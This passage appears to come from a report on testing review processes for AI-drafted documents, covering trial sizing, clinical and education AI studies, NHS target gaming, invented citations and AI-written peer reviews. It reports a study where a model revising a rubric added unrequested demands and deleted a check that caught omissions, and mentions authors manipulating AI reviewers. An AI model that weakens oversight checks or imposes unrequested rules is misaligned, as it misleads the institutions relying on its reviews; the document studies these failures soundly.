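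Say each partner receives 1,000 memos. The lenient one approves 950, and 60 of the 1,000 clients come to harm. The strict one approves 850, and 50 come to harm. The effect of approval, for the memos on which the partners would differ, is

(6.0% − 5.0%) / (95% − 85%) = 10%,

or ten extra harms per 100 extra approvals. A difference of ten clients could easily be luck, though. The plausible range for the effect runs from about −10% to 30%, so the method needs many thousands of cases.

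It also needs three things to be true:

- Cases reach the partners by chance. This fails if a secretary sends the difficult ones to the strict partner, which the firm can check by comparing the types of case each received.
- The partners affect clients only by approving or stopping memos. This fails if the strict partner also phones clients to explain the advice.
- The strict partner would stop every memo that the lenient one stops. This fails if one is strict about citations and the other about tone.

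Differences between reviewers also help with selective labels, because the lenient partner approved many memos that the strict one would have stopped, and those memos have outcomes. To test an automated gate, the firm can take the lenient partner's 950 approved memos, remove the 100 that the software scores lowest, and compare the number of harms among the remaining 850 clients with the number among the strict partner's 850 approvals. If the software's number is clearly lower, it chooses better than the strict partner at the same approval rate. The test works only for a gate at least as strict as the lenient partner, because nobody knows how the 50 memos the lenient partner stopped would have affected clients.

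### Randomised trials and their size

In a randomised trial, the institution lists the people it will serve, splits them at random into two groups, uses the new tool or check for one group, and follows both groups in the same way. It then compares the groups as originally assigned, even if some reviewers ignored the new check, because regrouping people afterwards would undo the randomisation. A trial doesn't require anyone to release a draft they believe is dangerous, because the institution can randomise an extra check on top of the usual one.

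Randomisation makes the groups alike at the start, but they can still influence each other afterwards. Doctors share tips and cover each other's shifts, so trials often randomise doctors instead of patients. An institution that can't make people use a tool can randomise the encouragement to use it, as Gallegos (2026) did in *Guidance Over Adoption* with an AI study assistant for econometrics students at a Chilean university. An evaluator can then divide the difference in outcomes between the groups by the difference in use, much as in the calculation for the two partners.

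Size is usually the main obstacle. If a share *p*₁ of people come to harm now, and the institution hopes to reduce it to *p*₂, the number needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 4% to 3%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0291) / 0.0001, or about 5,300 people in each group.

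| Harm falls from | To | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3% | 5,300 |
| 4% | 2% | 1,140 |
| 20% | 15% | 900 |
| 20% | 10% | 200 |

A trial that randomises doctors needs more patients, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. The correction is the one used earlier for planted errors. If it multiplies the number of patients by 1.5 and the trial loses touch with 10% of them, the trial needs about 8,800 patients instead of 5,300.

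### Better notes and similar recoveries in Nairobi

The tool in the story about the infant is AI Consult, which Penda Health uses in its clinics in and around Nairobi. It analyses what the clinician types and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must open a red warning but can disregard its advice. Here a person drafts and the software checks, the reverse of most gates discussed so far. The research on AI Consult is still useful for testing gates because it compares experts' ratings of the notes with what happened to the patients.

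*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool, and found that its apparent benefit depended on who was judging. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, whose model the tool used.

| Judge | Measure | Change with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Treatment errors | 22% fewer |
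| Independent doctors | Treatment errors | 13% fewer |
| Patients, by phone | Not feeling better | 3.8% instead of 4.3% |

The AI judge's assessment showed a larger gain than the doctors' did. The patients' figure, a relative fall of 12%, was close to the doctors' 13% but was not statistically significant. By the formula above, reliably detecting such a small difference would take about 24,400 patients in each group, more than the whole study could supply.

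A later randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Callers phoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and family doctors decided which cases counted as treatment failures. These included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unexpected emergency care and missed diagnoses. Neither the callers nor the doctors knew which clinical officers had the tool.

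Experts preferred the notes written with the tool. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it (plausible range 0.55 to 1.08). The adjusted result leans towards the tool while the raw percentages lean slightly against it, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but 8.6% of those in the other group. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics.

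The better notes may still have helped patients, since the results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, or ten fewer per 1,000, but their best estimate is five fewer. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 16,000 patients in each group, using their allowance for clustering. Missing patients could also have affected the result. The trial lost touch with only 90 people, but 61 were in the AI group, and each group had only about 100 failures.

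Better notes might bring only a small benefit for several plausible reasons. Many minor illnesses clear up within two weeks whatever the clinician does. Clinicians also often disregard the advice. Experts rated 91.8% of 1,000 red warnings mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet clinicians followed only 19.5% in full and ignored 23.2%. The tool may also have improved clinicians' notes more than the care they gave.

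Other results favoured the tool. The reviewers attributed no serious adverse event to it, although the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups, so a satisfaction survey would not have detected the better notes or any benefit to health.

### Chatbots that do well until people use them

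In Nairobi, the software's output reached patients through clinicians. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people use chatbots without a clinician. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

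| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the chatbots | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as those with one, but had 1.76 times the odds of correctly naming a condition.

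In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, people left details needed for the diagnosis out of their first message. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but people often left it out of their final answers. Chatbots also gave different advice to two people who described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, correctly sending one for emergency care and telling the other to lie down in a dark room.

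A review that examined only the chatbots' answers to complete questions would have approved them. Exam questions on the same conditions didn't reveal the problem either. In several cases, a chatbot scored above 80% on the questions while its users got fewer than 20% of the answers right. Simulated patients are cheaper to test with than real people, but they are an unreliable substitute. Their success at choosing the right care in each scenario was only weakly related to real people's success, and their success at naming conditions was unrelated.

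The participants were healthy people imagining an illness, so the study measured decisions rather than recoveries. The chatbots date from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, though Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether higher test scores will carry over to real users.

### Good homework and worse exams

In schools, the check is often a mark for homework or practice, and the outcome is what pupils can do later on their own. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. It took up four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classes, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised maths with a tool much like ordinary ChatGPT, and others with a tutor version with instructions designed to protect learning.

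Practice marks rose by 48% with the ordinary version and 127% with the tutor. In the exam, which pupils took without the tools, those who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had never had either tool. The tutor's safeguards removed most of this loss. But pupils who had used the tutor did not make a comparable gain in the exam, so a school that judged the tools by practice marks would have greatly overestimated both.

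In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) found a similar divergence over a much longer period. They followed 26,811 pupils in a Chinese county for up to 30 months and compared those who started using AI with those who never did. Within about six months, the users' homework marks had risen by 18% and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45, but their marks in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%.

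On average, AI users scored about 7% lower in the high-stakes entrance exams of June 2025, but many had started using it only recently. Those who had used AI for at least two years scored 18% lower in the college entrance exam and 24% lower in the high school one. An evaluation that stopped after a month would have found little. Mondal and Bhardwaj call this kind of mistake "temporal collapse", in which an evaluator mistakes performance with the tool at one moment for lasting ability.

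The losses were concentrated among the 81% of users who finished their homework suspiciously fast. Users who spent as long on it as non-users lost little, which suggests that the harm came from skipping the work rather than from using AI itself. But the users who took longer may also have been more motivated.

These pupils were not randomly assigned to use AI, and they reported their own starting dates. Users' marks closely matched non-users' before the users started, which supports the comparison. But an unrelated problem, such as losing interest in school, could still have led pupils both to turn to AI and to do worse. Strömberg and colleagues argue that falls this large were extremely rare among non-users. The size of the effect, 1.4 standard deviations, is also a reason for caution. The researchers explain that averaging marks across subjects narrows the usual spread and roughly doubles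 this figure, but half of it would still be very large.

Other experiments have found that AI help improves learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on maths problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help. The ChatGPT group's scores rose by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those without help. Human hints produced a smaller gain than ChatGPT's, but the difference could have been due to chance. Strömberg and colleagues also cite a study by Kestin and colleagues in which first-year physics students at Harvard learned more in less time from a purpose-built AI tutor than from an active-learning class. Researchers designed the help in these studies for learning, whereas the Chinese pupils chose their own tools and mostly seem to have used them to finish their homework.

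A school could test AI feedback on essays in the same way. It would randomly assign pupils to receive feedback from AI or from a teacher. A term later, each pupil would write an essay without help, and markers who don't know which kind of feedback each pupil received would grade it.

### A trial for a legal aid office

A legal aid office could run a comparable trial with tenants who have received an AI-drafted memo. After the usual lawyer signs each memo, a computer would randomly assign half the memos to a housing specialist, who would check the advice against the lease and search for contrary cases. The other tenants would get the usual service. Using a separate specialist keeps the usual lawyers from applying the extra check to everyone.

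The outcome would be whether, within six months, the tenant had lost her home or owed money that the memo hadn't warned her about. A caller who didn't know which group each tenant was in would ask her, and court records would cover some of the tenants who couldn't be reached. Winning or losing in court would be a worse measure, because many disputes never get there and some tenants have weak cases no matter how good the advice is.

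The office would have to plan for a small effect. In the first section's example, 7.1% of approved memos were seriously flawed. If a serious flaw raises a tenant's chance of a bad outcome by 40 percentage points, even a specialist who corrected every serious flaw would lower the overall rate of bad outcomes by only 2.8 points (7.1% × 40). If the rate is 20% now, the office would need about 3,000 tenants in each group to detect a fall to 17.2%, or about 3,800 if it can follow up only 80% of them.

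That is too many for most offices, but the office could concentrate on the cases where memos go wrong most often. If a blind re-review found serious flaws in 25% of memos about eviction notices, correcting them all could lower the rate by ten points, from 30% to 20%. Detecting that fall takes about 290 tenants in each group, or 360 allowing for the same losses. An office with 15 such cases a week could enrol all 720 in about 48 weeks.

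### Options for smaller institutions

A clinic with three doctors can't follow 10,000 patients, but it can join others that use the same drafting tool. Ten clinics with 1,060 patients each would together reach the 5,300 per group needed to detect a fall in the harm rate from 4% to 3%, if they randomised individual patients. They would first need to agree on a definition of harm and a follow-up date, because results collected under different definitions can't be combined.

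Choosing a more common outcome also helps. If a pharmacist calls to query a prescription after 20% of visits, the clinic needs hundreds of patients instead of thousands. But the clinic is again relying on a proxy, so it should check that the queries concern errors that could hurt someone.

Measuring outcomes on a scale takes fewer people than counting rare harms. To detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in essay marks, a school needs about 175 pupils in each group (2 × 7.84 / 0.3²). It would need more if whole classes received the same kind of feedback, because pupils in a class share a teacher.

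When a harm is rare, a firm can start with the clients who had a bad outcome and check the memos they received. It finds 40 such clients, picks 160 at random from those who didn't have a bad outcome, and has all 200 memos examined by readers who don't know which group each came from. Suppose the readers find serious flaws in 12 of the 40 and 16 of the 160. The odds of a serious flaw are then 3.9 times as high among the harmed clients, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 9.0. That would be good evidence that such flaws are connected with real harm, although it can't show how many clients are harmed overall. The firm has to find the 40 through something other than complaints about its advice, such as court lists or routine calls, or it will mostly find clients who already knew their memo was wrong.

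## Detecting gaming that develops over time

A seeded test, a blind re-review or a trial measures how well a review process worked at the time of the test. Partners at a firm who caught a third of the planted errors in January may catch far fewer by December, even if nobody has changed the rules or acted in bad faith.

Drafters learn what passes review. An associate whose memos were twice returned for lacking a section on contrary authority will include one in every memo, and will sometimes write it without doing the search. The pressures described in earlier sections also build up after launch: selection and training favour drafts whose faults partners miss, growing volume leaves partners less time for each memo, and long runs of sound drafts make them less watchful. All of this raises the approval rate even as the review becomes less reliable.

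### Hospital targets in England

Institutions showed this pattern long before they used AI. From 2001, the British government published a rating of zero to three stars for each NHS trust in England. These trusts are public bodies that run hospitals, ambulances and other health services. Chief executives could lose their jobs if their trusts missed a few key targets. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines how the trusts responded.

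Reported performance improved sharply. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. Ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Before the ratings, some managed only 40%, but by the end of 2002–03 even the worst managed nearly 70%.

Inspectors then found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. In accurate records, the number of calls falls gradually as response times get longer. The corrected records had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly implied that staff had moved calls there from the following minute. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were sure they could see them within four hours.

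Services without a target could suffer. An eye department in Bristol met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, put the number of patients who lost their vision as a result at 25 or more over two years. They also describe family doctors who met a target to offer appointments within two working days by refusing to book anyone further ahead.

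Bevan and Hood point out that a met target could mean four things. The service might be good throughout, or good only where somebody measured it. It might have met the target in a way that defeated the target's purpose, or someone might have altered the data. Neither the government nor the public could tell from the reported figures which had happened.

Independent patient surveys helped a little. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients had spent less than four hours there, but only 77% of patients surveyed said the same. Patients may misremember a long wait, so the gap doesn't prove that hospitals altered records. The patients' figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, which suggests that part of the improvement was real.

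### A measure that earns nobody a reward

The survey was informative because patients supplied the answers and the four-hour target didn't depend on those answers. *Beyond Targets*, a commentary on similar targets in New Zealand, similarly distinguishes a measure from a target: a hospital needs to know how long patients stay whether or not anyone sets a limit. An institution can also separate measures from targets in its own monitoring.

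1. Choose one measure of substantive quality or outcome that affects nobody's pay, ranking or contract. Keep the results away from the drafters and out of the supplier's training data.
2. Start recording it when the gate opens, and always collect it in the same way.
3. Plot it beside the approval rate.
4. Decide in advance how far the two may part before somebody investigates.

A law firm could have specialists re-review 100 randomly chosen approved memos blind each quarter. Suppose that about 7 in 100 are seriously flawed at the start. The firm can keep a running total of the excess above 8:

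new total = old total + flawed memos − 8, or zero if the result is negative.

| Quarter | Approval rate | Flawed memos in 100 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.9% | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 95.3% | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 95.9% | 10 | 2 |
| 4 | 96.4% | 9 | 3 |
| 5 | 96.8% | 11 | 6 |
| 6 | 97.2% | 10 | 8 |

No single quarter in these invented figures is alarming. A gate that steadily let through 7% would pass 11 or more flawed memos in about one quarter out of eleven. But the excess accumulates, and a firm that had set its limit for the accumulated excess at 7 would investigate after the sixth quarter. A steady gate will also cross such a limit now and then, so crossing it is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove gaming. If approvals had risen while flawed memos became rarer, better drafts would probably explain the rise.

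The specialists' standards can also drift, so each batch should include a few memos from the first quarter to check whether the specialists still judge them the same way.

### Four warning signs

Scores may start to cluster just above the pass mark, say 70. The drafting tool may be rewording weak memos until they pass, as in the last section, but the same cluster can appear when conscientious associates who know the pass mark repair memos that would have scored 68 and then move on to the next client. The firm can have specialists compare these memos with older ones that got the same scores before the pass mark existed. If the newer memos are worse, a score of 70 now indicates lower quality than it used to.

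Documents may also grow longer or more alike as drafters reuse whatever worked last time. Software can measure how similar two documents are by turning each into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its wording and meaning. It then calculates the vectors' cosine similarity, *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A new template or a run of similar cases will also raise this figure, and harder cases need longer memos. The firm should therefore compare memos about the same kind of problem and ask whether a client would lose anything if the repeated passages were removed.

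Shorter review times are also ambiguous. Partners may be skimming, or they may be working faster because the drafts are cleaner and the software now opens each cited case beside the memo. The firm can find out which by planting errors in some memos and tracking the share that partners catch. If that share holds steady while review times fall, the firm has saved time without weakening its review.

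The remaining sign appears only if the institution looks for it. The firm writes a new set of criteria for the same qualities, tells no drafter, and scores current memos on both sets. A lower score on the new set might mean only that it is harder, so the firm also scores memos from before the old criteria came in:

adaptation = (old-set score − new-set score) now − (old-set score − new-set score) before.

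Suppose the early memos averaged 80 on the old criteria and 74 on the new ones, while current memos average 92 and 75. The gap has grown from 6 points to 17, so 11 of the 12 points gained on the old criteria don't carry over to the new ones. This can happen without any intent to game the review, because drafters who did exactly what the published list asked may have neglected things that nobody told them mattered.

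### Invented references in published research

Academic peer review is an unusually well-documented case of institutional review under growing pressure. Reviewers decide whether a paper is sound enough to publish, and the people who depend on them include doctors who treat patients according to published evidence. Almost nobody has been rewarded for keeping the number of invented references low, because until recently hardly any journal counted them.

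In May 2026, Maxim Topaz and colleagues published an audit in The Lancet of 2.5 million biomedical papers. They checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 that appeared in no database, in 2,810 papers. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one in 2,828 papers was affected in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

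The share of papers with invented references rose about tenfold. News reports described a 12-fold increase, but that figure is for the references themselves, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. There were 4 invented references per 10,000 papers in 2023, 51.3 at the end of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026, which is about a 14-fold increase overall. Raconteur mistakenly gives 56.9 as the number of papers affected.

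The timing fits the spread of language models, since papers written with their help would have reached the database from about mid-2024. Topaz's group mentions other possible causes, including changes in which journals the database covers and "paper mills" that sell manuscripts.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a different method on 111 million references from four collections. A search for a reference's title sometimes fails even when the source is real, so they took the failure rate from before language models as a baseline and counted only the excess. This excess also rose most steeply from mid-2024.

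The two audits give very different rates of invented references. In PubMed Central, the archive that Topaz's group searched, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references were invented by August 2025. The Lancet figure for the end of that year is about 0.013%, roughly twenty times lower. Topaz's group checked only references that carried a database identifier and then applied several filters, so it probably missed many inventions. Zhao's method could count some real sources as invented if authors have begun citing more obscure ones. The audits' agreement about the trend is therefore better evidence than either figure.

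Zhao and colleagues also measured how many invented references existing review caught. Moderators at arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before peer review, don't systematically check references, but the manuscripts they rejected had invented references at 4.5 times the rate of those they accepted. Even so, 78.8% of the invented references got through moderation. The researchers then traced 2,241 biology papers from a similar site to their published versions, where 85.3% of the invented references remained.

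Specialist AI conferences did no better. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports at least 100 invented references in 51 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025, each of which had at least three reviewers. That count comes from GPTZero, which sells a citation-checking tool, and the 51 papers are only about 1% of those it examined.

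The obvious check, searching for a cited title, is also becoming less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of references in Google Scholar that lead to no real publication but are listed because other papers cite them. A reviewer who searches for one of these titles will get a result and may reasonably conclude that the source exists.

Topaz's group wants publishers to check references automatically before peer review. That would remove many invented references, but the number remaining would no longer be a useful sign of an author's care. An author whose software deletes every nonexistent source can still cite real papers that don't support the claim, an error that Zhao and colleagues consider more common and harder to detect. Publishers would need a new measure, such as the share of randomly sampled citations that support the sentences they follow.

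### More papers and AI-written reviews

Submissions to large AI conferences have grown quickly. NeurIPS received 9,467 in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI, another large AI conference, received nearly 29,000 for 2026, about double the previous year. AAAI's reviewing committee tripled to 28,000, so it had more reviewers per paper than before. Any shortage was more likely of experienced reviewers, since a committee can't triple in a year without taking on many newcomers.

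The management journal Organization Science received more submissions after ChatGPT appeared, but not better ones. Cohen's *AI is flooding peer review* describes an analysis by the journal's editors, who found that submissions rose 42% and that by January 2026 the papers were much harder to read than five years earlier (by 1.28 standard deviations on a standard readability scale). Reviewers rejected papers with more AI-written text more often, so peer review still seems to have been working there. This pattern could also arise if weaker authors rely more on AI.

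Direct tests with AI-written papers remain small, such as the one by Kirgis and colleagues in which experts rejected both papers.

Reviewers have also started using AI. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) studied all 75,800 reviews for the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. A detection tool classified 21% as written by AI. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) warns that such figures probably miss many reviews in which a person made the judgments and AI polished the prose.

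The AI-written reviews were more alike than the others, with an average similarity across papers of 0.486, compared with 0.467. This difference is small, but Baumann and colleagues found a much larger one when they had AI agents review 60 of the papers. Questions that suit any paper tell authors little about their own, and one model used the phrase "how does the method handle" for 21.7% of the papers. The most common phrases in the conference's real reviews appeared for fewer than 1%.

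Scores from AI-written reviews also predicted the conference's decisions less well than human scores did. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. This doesn't establish which scores were right, because the people making the decisions had read the reviews and may have trusted the human ones more. The human averages also probably covered more reviewers per paper.

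Some evidence favours AI reviewing. AAAI gave authors an official AI review alongside the human ones, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) analyses 5,834 survey responses. Participants preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy, but found them too long and poor at separating major problems from minor ones. Because the survey collected opinions, it doesn't show how many flawed papers the AI would have stopped. Some authors have also tried to manipulate AI reviewers, and *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) describes this vulnerability.

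### When a model keeps revising the rubric

Criteria can also drift without any drafter targeting them. People often ask a model to check a rubric for gaps and ambiguities, and repeat this from time to time. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, October 2026) tested what these repeated reviews do to a rubric.

The experiment used 108 reports on the security of 12 invented computer systems, 36 of them correct and 72 with a known flaw. A report passed only if a model judge answered yes to every check in the rubric. One rubric was hand-written. A model drafted another and corrected it after seeing which of 36 sample reports deserved to pass. A model then revised each rubric four times. The table shows one run for each rubric.

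| | Start | After four revisions | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written: correct reports passed | 97.2% | 5.6% | 94.4% |
| Hand-written: unexpected omissions caught | 0% | 91.7% | 0% |
| Corrected from samples: correct reports passed | 83.3% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| Corrected from samples: unexpected omissions caught | 100% | 8.3% | 100% |

An unexpected omission is a real security weakness that the report leaves out and the rubric's author didn't know about. In the hand-written rubric, the model added demands that the task didn't make, such as advice on how to fix each problem. Even slightly excessive checks can reject many correct reports when a report must pass all of them. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct reports independently, only about 60% of correct reports (0.95¹⁰) will pass.

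In the other rubric, the model deleted a check for whether the report mentioned every other real weakness, on the grounds that the check was "vague". That check had been catching the omissions. An institution would quickly notice if its gate began to reject almost everything, but this second kind of damage would hardly show in an approval log, because correct reports passed almost as often as before.

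Asking the model to test its own rubric didn't help, because it wrote the sample reports to its own standard. The judge agreed with the model's pass or fail labels on at least 71 of the 72 samples, but the rubric still failed 94% of the correct reports in the main set.

Asgari and colleagues got the best results by combining two safeguards. One freezes every check that came from a person or from labelled samples, so that the model can't delete or rewrite it. The other scores each check using labelled reports. If a report fails *k* checks, each of those checks gets 1/*k* of a point, which counts as credit if the report is flawed and as blame if it is correct. The model may not delete a check that is the only one to catch some flawed report, or add one that receives any blame.

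Together, these rules kept 9 of 10 series of revisions within five points of their starting quality on systems held back for testing. Neither was enough alone, because the freeze let in some harmful new checks and the credit rule couldn't protect a check for a rare flaw with only one labelled example. A simpler test accepted a whole revision if results on the labelled reports held up. It let through one revision that cut the share of correct reports passed from 95.8% to 70.8% outside that set.

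The combined safeguards restored the starting level on one of two sets of human-labelled documents and recovered about half of the loss on the other. All the judges and revisers were Claude models, and some results rest on only 8 to 12 omissions. The safeguards also preserve any flaws present at the start, so the protected hand-written rubric still caught none of the unexpected omissions.

### Secret and rotating criteria

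If drafters adapt to criteria they know, an institution could withhold the criteria. Bevan and Hood recommend leaving some uncertainty about how performance will be assessed, while making the process public and publishing the details afterwards. They compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are switched on.

Bevan and Hood's most extreme example is Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 patients. Statistical monitoring of old death records would have identified him in 1988, according to the inquiry into his crimes. Bevan and Hood argue that if Shipman had known the threshold while he was practising, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below it.

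However, secrecy also harms honest people. Someone who applies once for housing support and fails on a criterion she has never seen learns only that she failed, so she can't correct her form or argue that the criterion is unreasonable. Secrecy may not stop determined gaming for long either, because a supplier whose tool sends in thousands of applications can work out the hidden criteria from the results.

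An institution can avoid much of this by publishing all its criteria and hiding only which ones it will check. Suppose there are 30 criteria, the institution checks 10, and a document must meet at least 8 of those 10. A drafter who satisfies only the 10 criteria that are always checked passes every time, but would pass about 3 times in 10,000 if the 10 were chosen at random for each document. The institution should check a resubmitted document against the same 10 criteria as before. Otherwise, a drafter could keep resubmitting a weak document until it passed by luck.

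The International Conference on Machine Learning did something similar in 2026 when it published a rule but kept the check secret. Some reviewers had agreed not to use AI, and the organisers marked the papers they sent out so that they could detect AI-written reviews. Baumann and colleagues report that the organisers flagged about 1% of reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions. The reviewers knew the rule and could obey it without knowing how it would be enforced, though Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* calls this a trap.

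An honest application can still fail a random check by chance. With the 30 criteria above, an application that meets 27 will fail about 3% of the time, because the check happens to include all three criteria it misses. The institution should check a failing application against the full list before rejecting it, and tell the applicant which criteria it missed.

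## Repairing a gate that fails

If a seeded test shows that a firm's partners catch only a third of seriously flawed memos, the firm first needs to find out which kinds of flaws they miss, because each repair works only on some kinds. Telling partners to be more careful, for example, won't help one who hasn't seen the lease spot that a memo omits its notice clause.

### Matching the repair to the flaw

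| What gets through | Repair | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or unsupported statements | Link each claim to its source | Transcriptionists who checked notes against recordings removed 91% of significant errors | Someone must open the links |
| Omissions | Search for them separately, starting from the source | 88 of 127 errors in AI scribes' drafts were omissions, which shows the need but not the effect | Listening to the recording or reading the file |
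| Errors missed in haste | More time for high-risk documents | Mostly indirect | Less time for other documents |
| Errors the drafter overlooks | A checker who did not draft | The transcriptionists again | The checker has to learn the case |
| Errors only the person served can see | A way to correct the record | 21% of patients who read their notes reported a mistake | Staff time to answer |

Links to cited passages save time. If finding and reading a passage takes five minutes, checking a memo with 30 citations takes two and a half hours. If the software opens each passage beside the sentence that cites it, the check might take half an hour. But AMWA Northern California's *The Verification Bottleneck*, an account of a 2026 conference talk on AI-drafted documents for drug regulators, warns that someone still has to judge whether the source is the right one and supports the conclusion. In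 the governance experiment from the first section, Canale examined 127 purchasing reviews that had failed on their evidence. All 205 supporting entries cited sources that the models had read. Some failed only on a formatting rule, but others left out the decisive fact.

A search for omissions has to start from the recording or the client's file. Canale built two versions of a project with identical text in all 26 Word documents. The correct decision was to approve one version and send back the other, but the supplier's background check results differed only in a separate data file, so nobody who read only the Word documents could get both right. A clinic can't replay every consultation, but it could replay those of patients whose medicines have just changed.

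A firm can spend more time on risky documents without increasing its total review time. Suppose it spends 20 minutes reviewing each of 100 memos, and half of its ten seriously flawed memos are among the 20 about evictions. It could instead spend an hour on each eviction memo and ten minutes on each of the others. If the share of flawed memos it caught rose from 33% to 60% for evictions and fell from 33% to 20% for the rest, it would catch four flawed memos instead of an average of 3.3. If a flawed eviction memo also does five times as much harm as any other flawed memo, the harm from missed flaws would fall by about 30%. These catch rates are guesses, and the firm would have to test both groups to find the real ones.

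Leaving only the hard cases to people saves less time than it seems to. In Canale's example, people keep 20% of cases, which take twice the average time and so make up 40% of the original work. If each case now takes 50% longer because the reviewer must work out what the software did, people still work 60% of the original hours, before counting spot checks and maintenance.

A checker who did not draft the document can read it without the drafter's assumptions, but knows less about the underlying material. According to AMWA Northern California, people who write a clinical study report learn where the data are odd, while someone reviewing an AI draft has to work that out separately. The emergency doctors in Seoul who edited AI discharge notes already had this kind of knowledge. A clinic can have the doctor who saw the patient confirm the physical findings and someone else compare the rest of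 the note with the recording.

Patients can correct other errors if the clinic sends them a short list of their medicines, allergies and next steps soon after the visit. A named person has to answer each reply and pass corrections to anyone who already has the note. This won't help the tenant with a misread judgment. Some patients won't reply, so the clinic still needs the random phone calls described earlier.

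AMWA Northern California recommends several of these repairs but gives no measured effects. An institution that adopts one should therefore run seeded tests routinely to compare catch rates before and after the change. If the fault lies in a rubric used for training, changes to the review will come too late, and the training remedies discussed earlier are a better place to start.

### Two checkers who miss the same errors

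Another common response is to add a second reviewer, increasingly an AI system. How much this helps depends on whether the two reviewers miss the same things.

Suppose that 100 errors pass two checkers, each of whom would catch 60 when working alone. If their misses are independent, the second checker catches 60% of the 40 errors that the first missed, and 16 get through. If the second catches only 20% of those 40, then 32 get through:

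share that gets through = (1 − first catch rate) × (1 − second catch rate on what the first missed).

The second checker removes 24 errors in one case and eight in the other, so each extra catch costs three times as much when the misses overlap. The firm can't see this difference in the second checker's own catch rate, which is 60% in both cases, because a checker who finds only eight of the 40 missed errors can also find 52 of the 60 that the first checker caught. To measure the overlap, the firm has to give both checkers the same seeded drafts separately and count the errors that neither finds.

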